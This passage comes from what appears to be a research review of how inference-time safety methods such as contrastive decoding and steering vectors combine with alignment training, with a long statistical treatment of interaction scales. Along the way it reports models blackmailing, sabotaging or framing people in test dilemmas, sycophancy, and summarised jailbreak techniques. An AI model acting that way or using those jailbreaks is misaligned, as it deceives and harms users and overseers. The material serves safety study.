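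High values of α damaged the text. When the prompt asked how to make a fake credit card, Zephyr's reference model gave instructions and the trained model advised against it. At α = 9 the model still refused, but with garbled words. In another task, a model had to rewrite a list of arguments as prose without adding any of its own. Raising α to 1 reduced the additions, but at α = 4 the model copied the arguments verbatim and inserted stray characters. These are single illustrations. Liu and colleagues did not measure refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts, so their results do not test the trade-off in the invented example.

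DeRa also doubles decoding time and memory because it runs two models. To avoid this overhead, *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) mentions using DeRa to find a good strength and then retraining the model at that strength. This is possible because training could have supplied everything the contrast contains.

Strengthening the effect of alignment training at inference time can still help. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, point out that even a perfectly trained model can prefer the worse of two answers if the reference model strongly favoured it. Suppose the reference model makes the worse answer 20 times as likely as the better one, and training multiplies the odds of the better answer by 9. The trained model still gives the worse answer about twice as often as the better one. A contrast with α = 1 multiplies the odds by 9 again,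 making the better answer about four times as likely as the worse one.

At each step, their own method discards every token less than a tenth as likely as the DPO model's first choice. From the rest, it takes the token whose probability DPO raised by the largest factor. This amounts to letting α grow without limit, with the filter there to keep the text fluent. As before, the model being decoded has had preference training, and the second signal is its own reference model.

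Berdoz and colleagues tested four models on six sets of human or AI preferences, scoring the answers with separate reward models. Their method beat ordinary greedy decoding from the same DPO model in 60% to 99% of comparisons. In most of these tests, however, the DPO training used only a tenth of the available data and updated only small components added to the model. On one dataset, DPO achieved only a small part of the possible improvement. It raised the average reward of a 3-billion-weight Llama model from 0.58 to 0.68, and the new decoding method raised it to 2.21.

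When Berdoz and colleagues let DPO update all the weights instead, the gain from decoding shrank. The comparison is clearest on HH-RLHF, a dataset of preferences for helpful and harmless answers. These are the average rewards for the same Llama model:

| DPO training | Before DPO | After DPO | With alignment-aware decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small added components only | −1.89 | −1.83 | −0.97 |
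| All weights | −1.89 | 0.18 | 0.29 |

The add-on effect fell from 0.86 to 0.11. Berdoz and colleagues' explanation, which the algebra also suggests, is that fuller training absorbs more of the preference signal and leaves less for decoding to use. The drop is some of the most direct evidence that the effects of a decoding method and alignment training can overlap. Light training plus decoding also did much worse than full training alone, so decoding was no substitute for full training on this dataset.

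The gains from contrastive decoding and alignment training overlapped only partly. OLMo-2-7B is an open model whose developers applied DPO to all its weights with a large mixture of preference data. DPO raised its reward from 1.51 to 3.27, and contrastive decoding raised it further to 3.84, adding about a third of DPO's gain. GPT-4 Turbo, acting as judge, preferred the new answers to those from greedy decoding in 71.5% of cases. Human raters who compared answers from a smaller model preferred contrastive decoding to greedy decoding 58.7% of the time, a modest margin given that the study's 502 judgements covered several comparisons.

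A further experiment supports the view that training can provide the same benefit. Berdoz and colleagues generated answers with their method and used them as preferred examples in another round of DPO. On one dataset, the retrained model beat the original in 58% to 62% of comparisons when both used greedy decoding, so part of the improvement remained without the method. A second round of the same procedure made the model worse.

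The method was less reliable on models trained with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used in many RLHF systems. It raised the average reward on two datasets but lowered it from 7.22 to 3.02 on a third. In theory, PPO and DPO have the same optimum, and the gap between trained and reference probabilities should reveal the reward with either. Berdoz and colleagues argue that PPO does not preserve this gap. Whatever the reason, a real model may be some distance from the theoretical optimum.

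They also replaced the reference model with one of Meta's smaller instruction-tuned Llama models. This contrast does add a second term, but that term isn't designed to separate good answers from bad. For an 8-billion-parameter DPO model, it raised the reward on one dataset, lowered it on another, and raised or lowered it on a third depending on which small model they used. Using the DPO model's own reference gave much better results on all three. The rewards measured the same preferences that DPO had learned, so the test favoured strengthening what DPO had taught the model over adding a new signal. Even so, the results show that adding a different signal doesn't necessarily help.

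### Contrasts between safe and unsafe prompts

Two methods from 2024 get the second signal from the model itself by changing its system prompt. In *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024) run the model once with a prompt that asks for safe answers and once with a "reverse" prompt that asks for harmful ones. They then subtract α times the reverse prompt's token scores from the safe prompt's scores, which lowers the probability of tokens that are much more likely under the reverse prompt.

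The largest gain, 13.98 points on a safety score, came from Alpaca, an early model with instruction tuning but no RLHF. Zhong and colleagues also tested Qwen-chat and InternLM-chat, two families of chat models trained with RLHF, on a multiple-choice safety exam. In English, the two Qwen-chat models gained 0.5 and 0.4 points, and the InternLM-chat models gained 0.7 and 1.0.

Models without RLHF had equally small gains on the same exam (0.5 points for Alpaca-7B and 1.0 for Vicuna-7B), so these small gains are weak evidence that contrastive decoding overlaps with alignment training. The exam probably measures what a model knows about safety more than how it responds to a dangerous request, and contrasting prompts may not improve that knowledge much. An RLHF model, InternLM-chat-7B, had the largest gain on the exam, rising from 73.3 to 77.0 in Chinese.

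Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Contrastive Decoding*, strengthen the contrast by optimising the two prompts. Their prompts are not words but lists of numbers placed before the user's text, which a few minutes of training adjust to produce as many refusals of harmful requests as possible in one case and as few as possible in the other. They tested seven models on five sets of 100 harmful requests, with ChatGPT as judge. These are the average shares of harmless responses for four of the models:

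| Model | Safe system prompt only | With the optimised contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, uncensored | 50.4% | 92.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, uncensored | 72.0% | 98.6% |
| Vicuna-13B | 92.2% | 97.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 92.4% | 97.2% |

The uncensored models were instruction-tuned on data without safety examples. Zhao and colleagues class the other two, Vicuna and Mistral, as strongly aligned, although Zhong and colleagues list Vicuna among the models with instruction tuning only. Vicuna and Mistral gained about 5 points, much less than the 42 and 27 points for the uncensored models, partly because they had so few harmful responses left to prevent. But the contrast also had less effect on their odds of a harmless response, which it multiplied by about 3, compared with 12 and 27 for the uncensored models. This fits with overlap, but the models also differ in many ways other than their safety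 training.

Part of the improvement came from optimising the safe prompt rather than from the contrast. On one set of requests, the uncensored Llama 2 gave harmless responses 52% of the time with a handwritten safe prompt. Subtracting the optimised unsafe prompt raised this to 82%, and optimising the safe prompt as well raised it to 96%.

The contrast helped Mistral far more against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its safety training. Zhao and colleagues tested two. One relied on role play, and the contrast reduced its attack success rate from 78% to 23%. The other banned the usual phrases of refusal, and its success rate fell from 41% to 2%. The add-on effect was therefore 55 and 39 points for the two jailbreaks, but only about 5 points for plain requests, because training had already dealt with most of those.

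Neither group showed how the contrast affects over-refusal in well-aligned models. Zhao and colleagues checked general ability on two uncensored models and one weakly aligned one. Zhong and colleagues compared answers on XSTest, a benchmark built to detect over-refusal, but used its unsafe prompts. They found that their models' general answers stayed as good or improved.

### A contrast with an uncensored model

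A later pilot study, reported in *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), did measure the damage to answers that were already safe. It used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an alignment-trained chat model. The contrasting signal came from an uncensored copy of the same model with a system prompt to obey every command, so the two differed in both weights and prompts.

As α rose from 0 to 1, the share of harmful responses fell from 12.28% to 6.55%, but the responses that had been safe to begin with became much worse. When GPT-4o compared each of these with its own answer, the model's score fell from 64.5 to nearly 0.

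The formula may explain much of this collapse. Like the two methods from 2024, Hu and colleagues' formula subtracts α times the second model's scores without raising the first model's weight to 1 + α. At α = 1, each token's score is just the difference between the two models' scores, so a common word that both models give a probability of 60% scores the same as a nonsense token that both give a probability of one in a million. DeRa's formula keeps the common word far ahead, and alignment-aware decoding filters out the nonsense token. The pilot shows that one crude form of contrast can ruin an aligned model at full strength, but a better-weighted contrast between the same two models might have done less harm.

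Hu and colleagues concluded instead that the contrast should apply only where it is needed. Their full system holds back the latest 40 tokens while a classifier checks the text. If the classifier flags the text as unsafe, the system deletes those tokens and rewrites them with the contrast switched on, up to five times. At α = 1, this reduced harmful responses to 4.57% while keeping a quality score of 49.63. Applying the contrast everywhere gave a quality score of 0.01.

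Some of the reduction came from the second attempts alone. With the same checks but no contrast, harmful responses fell to 10.06%, with a quality score of 58.34. Adding the contrast reduced harmful responses further to 4.57% but lowered quality by about 9 points. The figures also overstate the system's safety, because the same classifier triggered the rewriting and counted harmful responses afterwards. Harmful text that it cannot recognise would be neither corrected nor counted.

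### Limiting interventions on safe answers

Value-filtered decoding, which Einbinder and colleagues introduced in May 2026, applies the restriction as each token is chosen. The second signal comes from a small classifier that reads the model's activations and estimates the probability that the finished answer will be safe. Einbinder and colleagues compare this estimate with a threshold c, because multiplying the model's probabilities by the exponential of the estimate, as other methods do, would shift them at every step. The software draws a token from the model as usual, accepts it if the estimate is at least c, and otherwise draws again. If none of a fixed number of candidates passes, it takes the one with the highest estimate. When every token passes, the model's probabilities are unchanged.

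This design makes it possible to limit unnecessary interventions, meaning those on answers that would have been safe anyway. Let p be the probability that the unmodified model answers a given prompt safely. If the classifier were perfect, the share of safe answers that the filter disturbs would be at most

c ÷ (1 − c) × average of (1 − p) ÷ p

For c = 0.5 and prompts that the model answers safely 90% of the time, the limit is 11%. It falls to 1% for prompts answered safely 99% of the time, and rises to 100% at 50%, where it guarantees nothing. A filter of this kind therefore needs to change less as alignment training improves. A uniform contrast lacks this property because it changes the probabilities even when the answer is certain to be safe.

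Real classifiers make mistakes, so Einbinder and colleagues adjust the threshold on answers known to be safe until the rate of unnecessary interventions meets a chosen target. In their tests, the actual rate stayed close to the target.

The models Einbinder and colleagues decoded included Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both with alignment training, and Google's Gemma 4 E4B. In one comparison on three sets of prompts, the filter raised the share of harmless answers from 84% to 93.5%, from 76% to 93.5% and from 86% to 92.5%, with standard errors of about 2 points. Controlled decoding, one of the methods that use the exponential, reached 90.5%, 79.5% and 88.5% with the same classifier, though at the weakest setting they tried.

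These gains came under loose targets, which allowed the filter to intervene on up to 45%, 85% and 65% of the already safe answers in the three sets. Many of those interventions may have changed little, since the filtered answers stayed closer to the originals than any competing method's answers did, and safe answers did not become noticeably less helpful. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both provided the safety labels for training the classifier and judged the results, so the classifier may have learned that judge's errors as well as what is harmful.

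## Ceilings, scales and the interaction term

Alignment training reduces the number of harmful answers a model gives, so an intervention added afterwards has fewer to prevent. A small added effect may mean that training and the intervention fix the same failures, or only that the trained model had little room to improve. The conclusion also depends on whether researchers express the effect in percentage points, ratios or odds.

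Suppose researchers send the same harmful prompts to four versions of a model and record the attack success rate, the share of prompts that each version answers harmfully. These numbers are invented:

| | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Without alignment training | 40% | 20% |
| With alignment training | 10% | 5% |

This is a factorial design because it tests every combination of the two treatments, including no treatment. The top row gives the stand-alone effect of steering, and the bottom row gives its add-on effect. The interaction is the difference between the two effects.

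### The same results on three scales

Steering lowers the rate of harmful answers by 20 percentage points without training and by 5 with it, which looks like overlap. On a ratio scale there is no interaction, because steering halves the rate in both cases. Odds give a third result. The odds of a harmful answer are its probability divided by the probability of a safe one, so a rate of 40% means odds of 0.67, and 20% means odds of 0.25.

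| Scale | Effect of steering without training | Effect of steering with training | Combined rate that would mean no interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | −20 | −5 | −10% |
| Ratio of rates | × 0.5 | × 0.5 | 5% |
| Ratio of odds | × 0.375 | × 0.474 | 4% |

An attack success rate can't fall below zero, so an intervention can remove at most 10 percentage points from this trained model's rate. Any intervention that removes more than that from the untrained model's rate must have a smaller effect on the trained model, however it works. An interaction in percentage points was therefore certain before anyone ran the experiment.

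The ratio has a different weakness, because the result depends on whether researchers count harmful or safe answers. Steering halves the rate of harmful answers in both cases, from 40% to 20% and from 10% to 5%, so the ratios show no interaction. The same data show an interaction when researchers count safe answers, whose share rises from 60% to 80%, a factor of 1.33, and from 90% to 95%, a factor of only 1.06. Odds ratios avoid this problem, since switching from harmful to safe answers only inverts each ratio. When harmful answers are rare, their odds nearly equal their rate, so the odds ratio is close to the ratio of harmful-answer rates.

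Epidemiologists have long argued about the same choice of scale. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, weigh the arguments for each scale, and Whitcomb and Naimi (2023) report that recent work favours differences in risk. One reason is that these differences matter for public health and prevention regardless of the underlying biology.

Percentage points suit an operator's decision for the same reason. Over 1,000 attacks, steering prevents 200 harmful answers on the untrained model and 50 on the trained one. The operator of the trained model has to weigh those 50 against the drawbacks of steering. A method that lowers the rate from 0.02% to 0.01% also halves it, but prevents only one harmful answer in 10,000 attacks.

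Ratios and odds are better for questions about mechanism because they account for the lower starting rate. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained a model on documents about the principles Claude should follow and on stories about well-behaved AIs. Its blackmail rate in a fictional test fell from 65% to 19%, which they describe as more than a factor of 3. Starting from 19%, a second method could not cut the rate by another 46 points, but it could divide it by 3 again. Their claim that the improvements from their training methods "stack" is therefore easier to interpret as a claim about ratios.

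The logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, fits the theory of steering particularly well. Wolf and colleagues' guarantee sets a minimum factor by which a steering vector multiplies the odds. If a vector multiplied the odds by exactly that factor, whatever the model's starting odds, it would show no interaction in log-odds but could still show a large one in percentage points.

### The interaction coefficient

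Researchers often estimate the interaction with a logistic regression, which models the log-odds as a sum:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁S + b₂T + b₃(S × T)

Here p is the probability of a harmful answer. S is 1 with steering and 0 without it, and T is coded the same way for training. The product S × T is 1 only for the model that has both. The stand-alone effect is therefore b₁, the add-on effect is b₁ + b₃, and the interaction is b₃.

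The invented results give b₀ = −0.41, b₁ = −0.98, b₂ = −1.79 and b₃ = 0.23. They add up to about −2.9, the log-odds of 5%. A negative b₁ means steering makes the untrained model safer, and a positive b₃ means steering helps less after training. e^0.23 is 1.26, which is 0.474 divided by 0.375. If the regression modelled the logarithm of p instead, b₃ would be 0. If it modelled p itself, b₃ would be 0.15, or 15 percentage points.

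A paper that reports "no significant interaction" should therefore state which scale it used. The experiment may also have been too small to detect one, since detecting an interaction usually takes several times as many prompts as detecting a single method's effect.

Averaging over prompts can distort effects measured on the log-odds scale. Suppose a model answers half the prompts harmfully 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, for an average of 50%. A vector that divides the odds by 3 on every prompt lowers the two rates to 75% and 3.6%. The average falls to 39%, so the odds computed from it fall by a factor of only about 1.5. On a model that answers every prompt harmfully 50% of the time, the same vector lowers the average to 25%, and the odds fall by the full factor of 3.

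Training can change how much prompts differ in this way. This can produce an interaction in the averages even when the vector's effect on each prompt hasn't changed. Giving each prompt its own term in the regression reduces the problem.

### What independent failures predict

The 5% in the table is also the rate to expect if training and steering prevent failures independently. Training alone leaves a quarter of the original harmful answers, and steering alone leaves half. If steering also halves the failures that training misses, the two together leave an eighth of the initial 40%, which is 5%.

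Pharmacologists call this Bliss independence, after Chester Bliss, who defined it for poisons that kill in different ways. *Systems biology approaches for advancing the discovery of effective drug combinations* gives the example of two drugs that each hold a tumour's growth to 40% of what it would be without treatment. The predicted growth with both drugs is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. Less growth than that would count as synergy, and more as antagonism.

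Counting individual prompts shows how independent methods can still appear to overlap in percentage points. Of 100 prompts, the untreated model answers 40 harmfully. Assume that the combination prevents every failure that either method prevents alone, and that neither method causes new ones. The 40 failures then divide as follows:

| Which method alone prevents the failure? | Failures |
|---|---|
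| Either one | 15 |
| Training only | 15 |
| Steering only | 5 |
| Neither | 5 |

Training prevents 30 failures and steering prevents 20, but together they prevent 35, because 15 failures are counted in both totals. Those 15 are the interaction in percentage points, and the overlap is no larger than chance would produce. Researchers who run all four versions on the same prompts with greedy decoding can count these groups directly.

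Harvard Medical School's *combination rethink* divides cancer patients in the same way, into those who respond to one drug, the other, both or neither. Synergy can appear only in the small group that responds to both. A combination can therefore help a varied group of patients without being synergistic for any of them. Two safety methods could likewise be worth combining even if the pair did no better on each prompt than whichever method worked better on that prompt alone.

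Bliss also allowed for treatments that tend to work on the same cases. Vakil and Trappe (2019), in *Drug Combinations*, give his formula for the share of failures that two treatments prevent together:

E = E₁ + E₂ × (1 − E₁) × (1 − r)

E₁ and E₂ are the shares of failures that the stronger and the weaker treatment prevent alone, here 0.75 for training and 0.5 for steering. The correlation r measures how far the same cases respond to both. With r = 0, the formula gives a combined share of 0.875 and an attack success rate of 5%. The rate is 7.5% with r = 0.5, and it stays at 10% with r = 1 because steering prevents only failures that training already prevents. A combined rate clearly above 5% would suggest that the two treatments overlap more than they would by chance. A rate clearly below 5% would suggest that steering is especially good at preventing failures that training misses, or that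 the methods reinforce each other.

Bliss independence is a sensible baseline for methods that work in different ways. Its main rival, Loewe additivity, is for drugs that act on the same target, so that some of one can replace some of the other. Two such drugs are additive if half a dose of each works as well as a full dose of either. More generally, they are additive if

d₁ ÷ D₁ + d₂ ÷ D₂ = 1

where d₁ and d₂ are the doses in the mixture, and D₁ and D₂ are the doses that would produce the same effect alone. Pharmacologists often present the two models as competitors. Nyhoegen, Bonhoeffer and Uecker (2024), in *The many dimensions of combination therapy*, went back to the original papers and found that Loewe and Bliss had intended them for different situations.

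Critics of Bliss independence point to a "sham experiment", in which a researcher combines a drug with itself by mistake. A drug can't be synergistic with itself, yet Bliss's formula can classify it that way. Suppose a model answers 98% of attacks harmfully, and each dose of a treatment divides the odds of a harmful answer by 7. One dose lowers the rate to 87.5% and two lower it to 50%. Bliss independence predicts 78% for two doses, so the second dose looks strongly synergistic with the first.

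Contrasting a DPO-trained model with its own reference comes close to a sham experiment, because it adds more of what training taught. Loewe additivity is the better baseline for such a pair of methods. If the steering in the 2×2 table were just a further dose of training, and each dose multiplied the odds by a fixed factor, the combined rate would be 4% instead of 5%. Only a very large experiment could distinguish these two rates.

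Testing Loewe additivity also takes more work, because it requires results at several strengths of each method, whereas testing Bliss independence requires only one 2×2 table. Varying the strength is worthwhile whichever test is used. Vakil and Trappe note that the same two drugs can be synergistic at some doses and antagonistic at others, so an interaction measured at one steering strength may not hold at another.

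### Interactions that vanish or reverse

Psychologists ran into the problem of scales when they studied memory. In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) imagined an experiment in which people recall fewer items after a longer delay, and the drop is larger in one condition than in another. The larger drop doesn't necessarily mean that people forget faster in that condition, because the probability of recall is only an indirect measure of the quality of the stored memory, and the relationship between the two may be curved. Loftus drew four possible relationships. Forgetting was faster in that condition under two of them, equally fast in both conditions under the third, and slower in that condition under the fourth.

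The invented attack results also reverse, on a scale that an attacker might care about. If every attempt has the same chance of success, the average number of attempts needed is 1 divided by the attack success rate:

| | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Without alignment training | 2.5 attempts | 5 attempts |
| With alignment training | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |

With steering, the attacker needs 2.5 more attempts on the untrained model and 10 more on the trained one. On this scale, training and steering seem to reinforce each other.

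Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give an everyday parallel. On a 100-kilometre drive, going 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes if the original speed is 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes if it is 60 km/h. They call an interaction removable if some change of scale that keeps all the results in the same order can make it disappear.

An order-preserving change of scale cannot remove a crossover interaction, in which one method's effect changes direction depending on whether the other is used. Suppose steering lowers the attack success rate from 40% to 20% on the untrained model but raises it from 10% to 15% on the trained one. No such rescaling can turn that increase into a decrease. The same is true if training lowers the rate from 40% to 10% without steering but raises it from 5% to 8% with steering. Either result would be strong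 evidence that the methods interfere with each other.

Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, offer a simple check. A 2×2 table has three effects, the average effect of each treatment and the interaction, and the smallest of the three never supports a firm conclusion about the underlying process. In the original table, training lowers the rate by an average of 22.5 points and steering by 12.5. The interaction, measured as half the difference between the two effects of steering, is the smallest at 7.5 points, so a change of scale can remove it. In the crossover example, the interaction is 12.5 points and the average effect of steering is only 7.5, so the interaction is secure but the claim that steering helps on average depends on the scale.

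Garcia-Marques and colleagues add that the curve can lie in the causal process as well as in the measurement. In their example, registering early for a race and running with a friend each add a fixed number of training runs per week. Each extra run improves race times less than the one before, so the two factors interact in their effect on race times but not on the number of runs. Wolf and colleagues found an S-shaped curve, so steering and training could likewise have additive effects on the activations but not on the refusal rate. A curve can also hide a real interaction, so additive effects on one scale do not prove that two methods are independent.

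Researchers often overlook this. Wagenmakers and colleagues classified 66 significant interactions from the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging*, and only 4 were nonremovable. When they gave 100 people, mostly psychology students and academics, an example of a removable interaction, only 4 recognised it.

Removable interactions can still be useful. An operator who wants to know how many harmful answers steering prevents per 1,000 attacks has already chosen a scale, and the 15-point interaction is real on that scale. But it can't establish how training and steering combine inside the model.

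### A factorial regression on language models

An, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, show how to run such an analysis on language models, although they varied prompts rather than safety methods. Their system prompt told the model to put either truth or the user's satisfaction first. The user's message could contain any combination of four kinds of pressure: demands for obedience, insults, approval that depended on a pleasing answer, and "reality denial", an order to accept the user's account and ignore contradicting facts. This makes 2 × 2⁴, or 32, versions of each question.

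The study tested six models on multiple-choice questions from a pool of about 30,000 in English and Chinese. It measured whether the model answered correctly and, with another language model as judge, whether it gave in when the user suggested a wrong answer. For each model and outcome, the study fitted a logistic regression with terms for the system prompt, each kind of pressure, and the product of the system prompt and each kind of pressure.

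An and colleagues coded each factor as −1 or +1 rather than 0 or 1. Switching a factor on therefore changes it by 2, and the interaction as defined by b₃ is four times the coefficient they report. Converting their coefficients gives these effects of reality denial:

| Model and outcome | With the truth-first prompt | With the satisfaction-first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, odds of a correct answer | × 0.73 | × 0.20 |
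| Qwen3-14B, odds of giving in | × 2.6 | × 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, odds of giving in | × 3.6 | × 0.42 |

For Qwen3-14B, reality denial reduced accuracy far more when the system prompt also asked the model to please the user. The interaction in the second row was not statistically significant, and An and colleagues describe the open Qwen3 models' interactions for this outcome as close to zero. But the coefficient of 0.14, once converted, means that the odds ratio was 1.7 times as large with the satisfaction-first prompt as without it, so the result is weak evidence that the two factors act independently.

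Reality denial made Gemini 2.5 Pro more likely to give in under one system prompt and less likely under the other. Because the estimates cross over, no change of scale can remove the interaction. The average effect on this model was close to zero, so reporting only the average would have hidden both effects.

Every question appeared in many versions, and a hard question tends to be hard in all of them. An and colleagues therefore grouped the results by question when calculating uncertainty. Treating all the answers as independent would have made the estimates look more precise than they were.

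The same regression would work for safety methods, with alignment training replacing the system prompt, and steering and contrastive decoding replacing the kinds of pressure. It would need an added interaction term for steering and decoding, because An and colleagues' formula has no interactions between kinds of pressure. Researchers should also report the raw rate for every combination, because An and colleagues' tables of coefficients leave out b₀, and readers can't convert the effects into percentage points without it.

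### When no failures are left to count

None of these scales helps when a test finds no failures. Suppose that on 50 prompts the untreated model fails 20 times, the steered model fails 10 times, and the trained model never fails, with or without steering. Steering then appears to do nothing after training.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 50 independent prompts is (1 − p)⁵⁰. That chance is 5% when p is 5.8%, so zero failures in 50 prompts is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to about 6%. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives a good approximation of this upper limit. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 prompts without a failure.

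A test can easily miss a real improvement below that limit. Suppose adding steering halves the true failure rate, from 1% with training alone to 0.5%. A test of 50 prompts will find no failures 61% of the time without steering and 78% of the time with it.

Logistic regression doesn't solve the problem, because the log-odds of a zero probability are minus infinity. Loftus explicitly assumed that no probability in the experiment was 0 or 1. A common fix is to add half a failure and half a success to every cell of the table. In this example, the estimated effect of steering after training is then zero, but only because the fix makes the two trained versions identical.

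Results like these can also be mistaken for a nonremovable interaction, because steering seems to have an effect in one row and exactly none in the other. Wagenmakers and colleagues call this case "borderline nonremovable". The interaction is convincingly nonremovable only if the second effect really is zero, and a test at its floor cannot show that. The dispute over whether steering makes a fine-tuned Llama 2 less sycophantic depends partly on a floor of this kind.

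Harder prompts are the most direct remedy. For example, Zhao and colleagues' contrast helped Mistral far more against jailbreaks than against plain harmful requests. But a jailbreak that leaves room for improvement on the trained model may push the untrained model close to 100%, where the stand-alone effect is hard to measure. A test with prompts of varying difficulty avoids both limits.

Researchers sometimes build a harder test from prompts on which the trained model has already failed. If the model's answers vary randomly between runs, some of those failures would not happen again, so the steered model would seem to improve even if steering did nothing. Running the unsteered model a second time on the same prompts shows how much of the change is due to chance. Such a test is also a poor measure of the benefit of training, since it includes only prompts on which training failed.

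Graded scores recover some of the information that a yes-or-no verdict discards. A judge that rates harmfulness from 1 to 5 can distinguish a firm refusal from one that reveals a useful detail. But a graded scale also has a floor, and the step from 1 to 2 may not mean the same as the step from 4 to 5. An interaction measured on such a scale may therefore disappear if the scores are spaced differently.

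Log-probabilities can reveal smaller changes, because researchers can read from the model how likely a harmful answer is even when it never appears in the sample. If steering lowers the probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, a test of 50 prompts will almost certainly miss the change, while the log-odds fall from −6.9 to −9.2. Across a million such requests, the difference is 900 harmful answers. However, researchers usually measure only the first few words of an answer, and a model can still refuse after a polite opening or comply after a cautious one. Log-probabilities also make contrastive decoding look more effective, because it changes them by design whether or not the finished answers become safer.

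### Room for improvement depends on the test

A model can reach the lowest possible failure rate on one test and still fail often on others. Kutasov and colleagues studied fictional dilemmas in which Claude could advance its goals by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas, each with a response in which the assistant behaved well, lowered this only to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Using nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%.

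Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it. They saw the same pattern in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they had trained on artificial dilemmas of this kind. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training examples.

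A different set of training examples, in which a user faced the ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice, did better. A model trained on about 3 million tokens of these conversations did as well on the original test as one trained on the largest set of test-like dilemmas, which had 85 million tokens. The model trained on the advice conversations also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour in the audits.

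Suppose someone adds an honesty vector to the model that misbehaves in 1% of the dilemmas. The vector can lower that rate by at most one percentage point, and a run of 50 dilemmas would probably show no change. The audits may leave almost as much room for improvement as before training, so the same vector could look useless on the dilemmas and valuable in the audits. Kutasov and colleagues did not test a steering vector, and one computed from similar dilemmas might be as narrow as the training.

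## Steering added to fine-tuning and system prompts

The first public dispute over whether steering adds anything to training also depended on a test where scores were already as low as they could go. It began in the summer of 2023, when Nina Panickssery, then a trainee in an AI safety research programme, used a vector to increase or decrease sycophancy in Llama 2 7B Chat. Alex Turner, who had developed an earlier version of the technique, thought the vector had reduced sycophancy further than Meta's training had, and predicted that steering would still help after more fine-tuning. His post *Steering Llama-2 with contrastive activation additions* (2024) reports the experiment that followed.

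Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, doubted that the comparison with Meta's training meant much. He guessed that Meta had never trained the model against obvious sycophancy, and that doing so would fix the problem. He later added that he would be surprised if steering improved a model after large-scale, well-tuned training for the same goal, unless the vector used information that the training data lacked.

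Turner replied that the two methods extract different things from the same data. Once fine-tuning has made a model pick answer A with near certainty, the model can learn nothing more from that question through ordinary fine-tuning. A researcher can still append A to one copy of the prompt and B to another and compare the activations to obtain a vector, but that vector may not be useful. When Chen and colleagues trained models with a vector in place, adding it again afterwards eliminated the gain.

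### The sycophancy experiment

Panickssery, Turner and their coauthors fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on the same multiple-choice questions that had produced the sycophancy vector. One version learned to pick the sycophantic answer and another the honest one. They then asked open-ended questions, such as whether it is a good idea to pretend to like a friend's dress, and Anthropic's model Claude 2 judged the replies. These are the shares of replies it rated sycophantic:

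| | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned towards sycophancy | 6% | 12.5% | 32.5% |
| No extra fine-tuning | 1% | 8% | 22% |
| Fine-tuned away from sycophancy | 2% | 2% | 10% |

Adding the vector raised sycophancy by 14 points without extra fine-tuning and by 20 points after fine-tuning in the same direction. Turner called this superadditive, but warned that it was a single data point and said he generally expected slightly less than additive effects. On the odds scale there is almost no interaction, since the vector multiplied the odds of a sycophantic reply by 3.2 without the extra fine-tuning and by 3.4 with it.

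Turner also argued that if the two methods changed the model in similar ways, the vector would have lost most of its effect after fine-tuning. The odds ratios support him in that they show no overlap. But this fine-tuning had raised sycophancy by only 4.5 points, so there was little effect for the vector to overlap with.

The result was different for reducing sycophancy, which is what developers want. Fine-tuning alone cut the rate from 8% to 2%, and subtracting the vector from the fine-tuned model left it at 2%. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the argument took place, concluded that Greenblatt had been right, because fine-tuning had basically removed the sycophancy and steering had added nothing measurable. Turner replied that both methods had reduced sycophancy to roughly zero, which left no room for a further gain, so the test could not refute his prediction.

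Both were right about the data. Greenblatt's narrower claim, that training against obvious sycophancy would mostly remove it, held up well on these questions. Turner's prediction wasn't refuted, but only because the experiment couldn't test it in the direction that matters for safety. The smallest sample that would produce all nine percentages exactly is 200 replies per cell. At that size, 2% is four replies, and a vector that halved the remaining sycophancy would have prevented only two. A judge that wrongly flagged one honest reply in 50 would also have kept the measured rate at about 2%, even if the vector had removed all the remaining sycophancy.

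The post's opening claim that steering and fine-tuning are complementary therefore went further than the evidence. In the table, steering improved a fine-tuned model in one case, where subtracting the vector cut the sycophancy rate of the model trained to be sycophantic from 12.5% to 6%. This is relevant to a developer whose training has accidentally made a model more sycophantic, but it doesn't show that steering improves on training that worked.

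Greenblatt also objected that the researchers fine-tuned the model to choose between two letters and then tested it on free text. He considered this an unnatural way to train against sycophancy and expected more natural training to do better. Turner had chosen the design to compare how well steering and fine-tuning generalise from the same data. That is a fair question, but it is different from whether steering helps a properly trained model.

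### Steering on top of a system prompt

Panickssery and colleagues call their method contrastive activation addition (CAA) and build each vector from the mean difference described earlier. The final version of their paper covered seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility (letting people correct or change the model), coordination with other AIs at the expense of humans, a preference for immediate reward, and attitudes to being shut down.

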